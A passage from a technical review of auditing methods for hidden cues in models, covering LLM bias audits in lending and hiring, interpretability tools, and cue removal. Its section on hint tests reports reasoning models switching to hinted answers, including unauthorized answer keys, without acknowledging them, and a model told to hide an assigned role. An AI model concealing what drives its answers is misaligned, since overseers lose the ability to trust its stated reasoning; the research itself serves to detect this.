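The language effects are closer to the incidental cues in earlier sections, because they concern how someone wrote an application. In one pair, an applicant with a credit score of 743 wanted $73,937 for a vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version ("I've been pretty good about handling my money") and approved the formal one ("I have been diligently managing my finances"). Its explanation for the rejection called the vacation a "significant red flag", while its explanation for the approval said the applicant's finances outweighed that concern. It cited tone in only 2.4% of the cases where a change in tone flipped the decision.

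Religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions in a similar way. When a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation was added, approval was 3.7 percentage points more likely for a minority religion than for a majority one, or about 92 more approvals per 2,500 applications. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

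The 92 approvals are a net figure. The reported p-value, 9.15 × 10⁻⁷, implies roughly 350 flips, with about 220 favoring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. Many of these were probably random, because the researchers ran the models with some randomness and took one answer per version, so a flip in a single pair isn't proof that religion changed that decision. The randomness also makes the 12.4% harder to interpret, since a model has no reason to cite religion when its decision flipped by chance. If all the citations came from decisions that religion changed, Claude could have disclosed religion's influence in up to about half of those decisions (43 out of 92). Running each version several times would separate the flips caused by religion from the random ones.

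A model with few unverbalized factors can still be unfair. In a follow-up test, English proficiency moved hiring decisions by 21.5 points, far more than any factor in the table. The search left it out because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized factors in admissions largely because it discussed applicants' backgrounds openly. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers on original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1.

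To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow a preference and hide it. The search detected 34 of 40 hidden preferences and got the direction right for all 34. But these preferences involved factors the search had already proposed, so the test shows how well it detects the factors it proposes, not how often it proposes the right ones. Five repeats of the loan audit on Gemma 3 12B found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

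The search can also miss small effects. With 1,600 pairs and the strict threshold, it reliably detects only effects of about 4.6 points or more if a fifth of the pairs flip. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for only 35 of the 52 findings, but the method used to calculate them treats the paired results as two independent groups. McNemar's test is the better guide because it accounts for the pairing.

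### Hiring audits depend on the rest of the prompt

Employers already use software to screen applicants. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one supplier, Workday, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a simple hiring audit and fail a more realistic one. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, along with an instruction not to discriminate. In a bare prompt, the models treated the two versions almost identically. They then kept the instruction but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage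 points in favor of Black candidates.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description and they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but removing those phrases left it about the same.

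Removing names from résumés did not solve the problem either. Models favored candidates whose résumés listed an alumni group at historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College over those with one at Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal things besides race, but removing names resembles deleting a photograph's camera tags, which leaves the camera's marks in the pixels.

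Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the demographic signal. Race or gender did not appear as a factor in its reasoning for any of them. Arcuschin and colleagues, who reused the same set of résumés and always asked for reasoning, found smaller gaps of 3 to 5 points.

Newer models do better in simple audits. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap in the test by Gao and colleagues. All the other models they tested from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black candidates by up to 3.0 points. But the models had to answer in one word, and the prompt gave only the employer, job title, location and date. An employer that adds a page about its values and asks for the top 10% would need to repeat the audit with its own prompt.

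### Do reasoning models admit to using a hint?

Real biases are hard to compare with a model's stated reasons because nobody knows in advance which decisions they changed. Hint tests avoid much of this problem. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

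In 2025, Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge the hints they use, with six kinds of hint, including one hidden in metadata. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The metadata hint was a tag labeled "answer_key" placed before the question.

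| Hint | Times a model switched to the hinted answer | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Each hint appeared in 5,976 trials. The metadata tag changed the answer in about a quarter of its trials, and in roughly 460 of those cases, the reasoning contained no acknowledgment of it.

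The exact rates depend heavily on the judging method. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, as in the table, the acknowledgment rate for the professor's opinion was 53.9%. A second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, put it at 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% overall in this study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgment. Comparing kinds of hint within one study is safer than comparing results across studies.

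An answer key in a tag is also much easier to put into words than most incidental metadata. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested a formatting cue. They showed models several solved questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then put a square beside one option in a new question. When the square changed the answer, three reasoning models acknowledged its influence 17% to 35% of the time, and the best non-reasoning model did so 3% of the time. When the cue was a professor's opinion, reasoning models acknowledged it 59% of the time. Models may be less likely to mention a cue when it is a pattern rather than a statement, though two cues are too few to establish this.

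Training a model to reason also doesn't seem to make it more likely to disclose the factors that Arcuschin and colleagues studied. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each had three unverbalized factors in the loan task, and each cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its final answers. Newer commercial models still follow such hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Many show users only a summary of their reasoning.

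Instructions can make a model leave an influence on its answers entirely out of its reasoning. When Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Republican and hide the role, its rate of agreement rose by 23.4 points and its reasoning never mentioned the role.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) measures bias through a model's answers, so it doesn't rely on the model's stated reasons. It uses two versions of a case that differ in one attribute and divides the model's reasoning on each into ten equal parts. After each part, it makes the model answer immediately and compares the probability of "yes" between the versions. If the gap were 1 point after the first part and 6 after the last, the bias would have grown during the reasoning, even if every sentence looked neutral. The paper concludes that reasoning resolves some biases but creates more.

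### Five audit designs compared

The cases in earlier sections used several ways of testing for a cue, and each answers a slightly different question.

| Design | Example | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Cropping ink out of photographs of moles | The output depends on the cue being present | The edit removes other content too, or the model infers the cue from what remains |
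| Swap the cue | Exchanging dates, author labels or parameter names | How far one value moves the decision compared with another | The new value has other associations, or random variation looks like an effect |
| Match on the cue | Comparing hip X-rays from the same scanner and department | Whether the model adds anything to the matched facts | Nobody recorded some of the cues, and the result doesn't show which matched fact mattered |
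| Predict from the cue alone | Classifying mammograms by their file headers | The data contain a shortcut | A given model may not use it |
| Cut off the data in time | Counting only sepsis scores from before the first order | How well the model does before staff act | The cut also removes later hours, when patients are sicker |

Removing or swapping a cue changes the model's input, so it measures the cue's counterfactual effect directly. When auditors can't edit the cue, as with the scanner that took an X-ray, they can compare matched cases instead. A time cut-off works only for cues that appear at a known moment.

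Predicting the correct answer from the cue alone is the easiest test to run, so it is a sensible first step. But it can miss cues that affect a model's answers. The date in a system prompt is unrelated to which answer is correct, so predictions based on it would be no more accurate than chance, yet changing the date altered individual answers.

Repeating a test with identical inputs is a useful addition to any swap. If 5% of decisions flip when nothing has changed, a 6% flip rate after a swap is weak evidence of an effect.

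The quality check in the blind-spot search discarded 42% of the proposed factors because the edits changed too much besides the factor being tested. When shortening a résumé, for example, the editing model also removed achievements, and when making a school less prestigious, it often replaced a bachelor's degree with a two-year one. The search therefore provides no evidence on whether résumé length or a school's prestige affects decisions.

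Some imperfect edits remained. In the vacation example, the formal version said that the trip would let "my family and me" recharge, while the quoted part of the casual version mentioned only the applicant's own enjoyment, so tone may not have been the only cause of the change in Gemma's decision. The estimates also depend on how the edits are worded. When a model rewrote them three times, the estimated effect of one gender factor was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

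Even a clean edit can be ambiguous. Fluent Spanish is a skill, but it may also suggest ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues tested other languages on four models, with 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effect of French ranged from −0.5 to 2.0 and that of German from −2.5 to 1.0. This suggests that the models weren't simply rewarding an extra language. However, none of these effects was significant after correction for multiple tests, and Mandarin had a large effect on one model and little or none on another.

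By default, the search tests only the factors that o3 proposes after reading 30 inputs. A language model can easily suggest gender or tone, which people have written about at length, but it is less likely to suggest that "recipient_id" will make an agent choose an e-mail tool less often. Arcuschin and colleagues let people add their own candidates, and good sources would be logs of past failures and advice from people who know how the data was produced.

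**Metadata outside the text.** The proposing model reads résumés and applications, but not everything else the tested model receives. It would not see a date inserted by the chat template or the order in which the software lists its tools. It would also struggle to identify a factor that is the same in every input. The hiring task always used the same job description, so the search could not have discovered what Karvonen and Marks found by changing the description of the employer.

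An auditor can reduce this gap by recording the complete request the model receives, including the system prompt and any file headers, and adding each field to the list of candidates.

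## What interpretability tools have found and missed

A counterfactual audit can test only the cues that someone thinks to check. Interpretability tools examine how a model reaches its output, so they could in principle reveal a cue that nobody suspects. In the classic example, they showed that an image classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

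*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on test photographs of horses.

For each photograph, the researchers made an *attribution map*, which shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's score for "horse" and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

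*R*ᵢ = sum over *j* of [ *z*ᵢⱼ / (sum over *k* of *z*ₖⱼ) ] × *R*ⱼ.

Here *R*ⱼ is neuron *j*'s share, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what neuron *i* contributed to neuron *j*. If a neuron has a share of 8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two earlier neurons, those neurons get shares of 6 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed the pattern because people rarely look through thousands of training images.

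An attribution map divides a score among parts of the input but doesn't show what would happen if the input changed, so the researchers edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari edit is the more convincing test because nothing else in the picture resembled a horse.

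Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated the search:

1. Make an attribution map for every image in a category.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size and shape.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and have a person look at the distinct ones.

For horses, the search found four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, they highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

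Individual maps had already revealed the tag, so the airplane finding is better evidence of the method's value. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software filled the extra space at the borders. In airplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand. After the clustering exposed it, they found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

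### Cues inherited from a shared model

Many developers now build classifiers on the output of a foundation model, a large pretrained network. A cue that dominates this output can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, showed this with PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub, and trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's output to detect COVID-19.

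The classifier's accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every image from the National Institutes of Health, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients in the GitHub collection as infected.

To find out why, the researchers extended relevance propagation to pairs of images. A foundation model treats two images as similar if it represents them with similar numbers, and the extended method traces that similarity to matching parts of the images. In pairs of X-rays from infected patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. The method did not require information about which collection an image came from.

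The general-purpose encoder CLIP had a similar weakness. It matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a printed logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every image. Two foundation models trained without captions matched the same photographs by the trucks themselves. The researchers suggest that CLIP favors text because text helps it match pictures with captions.

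*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to search a model's neurons by meaning. A second foundation model gives each neuron a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so an auditor could search for neurons related to "watermark" or compare the concepts that two models have learned. The method also links neurons to training examples and predictions, which matters because a neuron that responds to watermarks shows only that the model encodes them, not that they affect its predictions. A keyword search still depends on the auditor thinking of the right word.

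### Can an explanation reveal a cue nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on models they had deliberately made flawed. They trained one model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as flawed only if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to the category linked with the cue, and as sound only if it switched no more than 10%.

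The researchers compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. For hand X-rays, four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on a model that relied on the tag, but they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on a model that ignored it. For photographs of dogs, the simplest method scored slightly higher when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when the model used it (0.71). A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

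To simulate an unknown cue, the researchers made maps only for images without the tag, so the maps could not highlight it. For three of the four methods, the flawed model's maps differed from the sound model's, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But someone checking a single model would have no sound model to compare it with, and even with one, they could not tell from the difference that a tag was the cause.

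They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
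|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no kind of explanation led people to reject the flawed model, though attribution maps and concept scores made them somewhat more doubtful of it than of the sound one. Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on a concept the tester specifies. They also raised fewer false alarms, but they were poor at detecting background blur even when the researchers tested for it.

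These results don't contradict the discovery of the horse tag. The tag appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs, and Lapuschkin and colleagues examined maps for the whole category, whereas Adebayo and colleagues simulated a user who never sees an image containing the cue. Maps are more likely to reveal a cue that is common in the inspected images, visible to people, and confined to one place.

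*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposed a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do so. This score rates the explanation method, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people who saw explanations still failed to reject a flawed model. The later study of foundation models is stronger evidence that unknown cues can be found, because it found printed text on real X-rays without first specifying text as the cue.

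### Cues spread over the whole image

An attribution map shows which pixels affected a model's score, but not which property of those pixels did. A tag occupies one corner of an image, but scanner noise or the effects of resizing can cover all of it. A map may therefore highlight an organ because the scanner noise there affected the score, and a doctor would reasonably conclude that the model was examining the organ.

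Kauffmann and colleagues found this problem in software that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of defect-free ones. The maps mostly highlighted real defects, but part of the score came from irrelevant background. The researchers then divided the score among wave patterns, from coarse to fine, like those JPEG uses, and found that the background's contribution came mostly from fine detail.

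Researchers tested the finding by switching to a resizing program that smooths out fine detail. The share of defects that the software missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the new program produced better images. This result supports the wave-pattern analysis, which had identified the weakness before the switch.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare maps from several models instead of asking a person to interpret one. Their method, OSCAR, uses three models:

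- the model under test
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the suspected cue and the answer are roughly unrelated
- a model trained to predict the cue itself

OSCAR divides every map into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across the test images to get one ranking per model. The tested model and the cue model may agree only because both rely on the middle of the image, so OSCAR removes from both rankings whatever the reference model's ranking can predict, then correlates what is left. A strong positive correlation means that the tested model gives more weight than the reference model does to the regions that reveal the cue.

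One experiment used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the cue. Sex isn't incidental metadata, but the method would treat a scanner label the same way. In the biased training set of 10,000 images, all but 25 of the images with fluid came from women, and all but 25 of those without fluid came from men. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network type and how the researchers divided the images. It moved towards zero as they added more exceptions to the pattern.

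OSCAR can detect reliance on a cue that people can't see, but someone still has to suspect the cue and label it. It also needs images that line up with one another and enough data to train the reference model. Its evidence is correlational, so a high value is a reason to test whether changing the cue changes the model's answer.

### From probes to weights

The chest X-ray experiment also shows why a successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses a cue. In one type of network, a probe identified the patient's sex almost equally well whether the training data was heavily biased (AUC 0.924) or balanced (0.909), even though the network trained on biased data was much less accurate for its worst-served group.

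A probe learns its own weights, so it can predict the cue from combinations of internal numbers that the model's final layer doesn't use. Probes for test recognition in language models have the same limitation.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* compares the probe's weights with those of the model's final layer. Each set of weights is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the model's internal space. The similarity of two directions *w* and *v* is

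cos(*w*, *v*) = (*w* · *v*) / (|*w*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The analysis first discards directions in which the training images hardly vary. The researchers also compared weights from unrelated tasks to see what values to expect by chance, and these clustered tightly around zero.

The researchers found that the fetal-ultrasound network's weights for body parts and scanners were nearly at right angles, then trained another network to recognize both at once. This raised the AUC for identifying the scanner from 0.91 to nearly 1.00, but the two sets of weights still had little in common, so encoding the scanner more strongly did not by itself make the network use it to recognize body parts.

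They next examined a published model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights were moderately aligned with those for cervical length, which doctors use to judge the same risk. Alignment with the scanner was weak, although a probe could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.77. The weights were also moderately aligned with those for pixel spacing, the real distance each pixel covers. Pixel spacing describes how a machine made the image, but the developers had deliberately supplied it to the model, and a model needs it to convert pixels to millimeters.

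The weights for birth weight were strongly aligned with those for premature birth, as a doctor might expect, but the probe could barely predict birth weight (an AUC of 0.61). The researchers dismissed the alignment as meaningless because the analysis is informative only when the probe can predict its target.

If a model with low alignment fails on a new scanner, a scanner shortcut could still be the cause, although *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* claims that its method rules this out. The method compares straight-line directions at the final layer, and the paper acknowledges that real shortcuts may combine several factors in more complicated ways. An earlier layer could mix information about the scanner and the anatomy without producing a clear alignment at the final layer.

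### Moving a date between two prompts

*Activation patching* tests more directly whether a model uses a piece of information. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, used it to study how language models handle outdated documents. They collected 50 pieces of once-correct guidance that official sources had later replaced. Each prompt contained the old document, a question, two possible answers and an evaluation date, the date for which the model should answer. The old answer was correct for an early evaluation date and wrong for a late one.

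Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B chose the old answer 12 percentage points more often when it was still correct than when it was not. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 14 points. A model that always answered correctly would score 100. Also telling the models in the prompt when the guidance had stopped applying raised the difference to 100 points for Qwen and to 94 or 100 for Llama, depending on the layout.

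For the patching experiment, the researchers selected 20 items for each model on which the model's preference changed correctly with the evaluation date. They copied the model's internal state at the evaluation date from the early-date prompt into the late-date prompt and measured how far its preference moved towards the old answer. They measured this in *logits*, the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities. A shift of *x* logits multiplies the odds of the old answer against the new one by e^*x*.

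| Change to the late-date prompt | Shift in Qwen2.5-72B | Shift in Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the evaluation date in the text | 23.07 | 7.78 |
| Copy in the state at the evaluation date | 23.08 | 7.82 |
| Copy in the state at the document's own date | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Copy in the prompt's own state | 0 | 0 |

A shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds by about 2,500, and a shift of 23.08 by about 10 billion. Copying the state in the opposite direction moved the preference back by a similar amount, so the evaluation date controlled the answer on these items.

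The result shows less about the inside of the model than it appears to, because the researchers copied the state at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text. Copying the date's state there does almost the same thing as editing the date in the prompt, which is why the top two rows of the table match.

The small shifts for the document's own date show that copying a state does not disturb the model in general. They don't show that the model ignores that date, because it was the same in both prompts. The experiment used selected items, so it shows only that the evaluation date can control an answer. The 12- and 14-point differences show that it often doesn't when the prompt gives only dates.

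The researchers learned more by following the information through later layers, copying the state at the end of the prompt, where the model settles on its answer, one layer at a time. Both models have 80 layers. In Llama, the date's influence on this final position was clear by layer 31, and by layer 39 it accounted for 75% of the full effect. In Qwen, it became clear at layer 55 and reached 80% by layer 63. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, produced most of the early effect.

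Ahmed and colleagues then looked for the individual attention components responsible. They chose candidates using ten items and tested them on the other ten, which guards against picking components that seemed important only by chance. The effect appeared again for eight of ten candidates in Qwen and seven of fifteen in Llama. The same components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number passed a threshold, so they are not specific to outdated documents.

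### Features that tracked the form of an answer

Patching usually starts from a known difference between two prompts. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds could help when nobody knows what to look for. But a person might name a feature after the intended property when it responds to an incidental one.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own method. They collected 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states as it processed these texts, and looked for features that distinguished good reasoning from bad.

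The full set of 16,384 features did not separate the two groups, scoring 0.005 on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (perfect separation). Keeping only the features that differed most between the groups raised the score to 0.79. But the researchers had selected those features using the same texts, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

The groups also differed in form. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward texts were also longer (a median of 1,211 words against 453) and more often had a properly closed reasoning section. A simple classifier given only these three features reached an AUC of 0.70. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether the text contained a complete answer, not how good the reasoning was.

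The 0.70 has a wide margin (±0.20), and the experiments were small single runs. A classifier that used the text's words reached about 0.83 even without the formatting cues, so the three facts don't explain all of the difference. Some of the rest could reflect better reasoning, or it could come from topic or style. The features therefore can't serve as evidence of good reasoning until they outperform simple classifiers like these. Nagilla and colleagues also didn't switch off any feature to see whether the model's reasoning changed.

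A control classifier exposed shortcuts in mammogram collections before anyone trained a model. The same test is just as useful for checking an interpretability result.

### Removing a known cue

Researchers can try to delete a cue they find inside a trained model, but this has had mixed results. Achara and colleagues removed the direction that encoded a patient's sex from their biased networks, and classification performance did not change. The final layer may not have used that direction, or the network may have held the same information elsewhere.

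Ahmed and colleagues tried to steer a Qwen model back to current answers after an outdated document had misled it. The best setting corrected 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than steering in random directions. A check showed that steering was strong enough to change most of the model's answers, so the problem was the direction they had chosen.

Training a model to keep the cue separate has worked better. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this on chest X-rays and retinal scans. The cue was the patient's sex in the X-rays and a filter imitating noise from the imaging equipment in the retinal scans. In the training data, the cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. In the hardest test, they reversed this link, so a model relying on the cue would usually be wrong.

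The simplest repair was rebalancing, which shows the model the rare combinations of cue and diagnosis more often. Adversarial training adds a second model that predicts the cue from the first model's internal state, and trains the first model to make those predictions fail. The remaining methods in the table split the internal state into one part for the diagnosis and one for the cue, and penalize any statistical link between them, measured by distance correlation or mutual information. "Cue readable" is how often a simple classifier could still identify the cue from the part of the state used for the diagnosis. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

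| Repair | Chest X-rays: AUC with link reversed | Chest X-rays: cue readable | Retinal scans: AUC with link reversed | Retinal scans: cue readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
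| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

Rebalancing alone solved most of the problem, even though the cue remained easy to read in the retinal scans. Removing the cue more thoroughly raised the AUC on retinal scans from 0.90 to 0.98 but made almost no difference on chest X-rays.

Removing a cue can also remove part of the real signal. If the cue and the diagnosis agree in 95% of the training images, a perfect disease detector would also identify the cue correctly 95% of the time. A penalty for encoding the cue then discourages the model from encoding the disease. Rebalancing removes this correlation, which may be why it raised the AUC of the distance-correlation method from 0.49 to 0.85 on chest X-rays. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual-information method did well without rebalancing, although it took 52 minutes to train instead of 3.

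A poor choice of method can make a model worse. A method that instead measured the link with maximum mean discrepancy lowered the AUC on ordinary chest X-rays from 0.79 to 0.74. Distance correlation with rebalancing reduced the diagnosis part of the state from two dimensions to nearly one. This did no harm here because the model only had to answer yes or no, but it could discard useful detail if other tasks relied on the same state.

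All these repairs need a label for the cue on every training image. Müller and Berens tested only one cue at a time, so a repaired model might still switch to another cue, as the knee X-ray network did. Rebalancing also can't separate a cue from a disease when the two are linked for a medical reason. For example, a model that can no longer recognize the portable X-rays taken of bedridden patients may lose some information about how sick those patients are.
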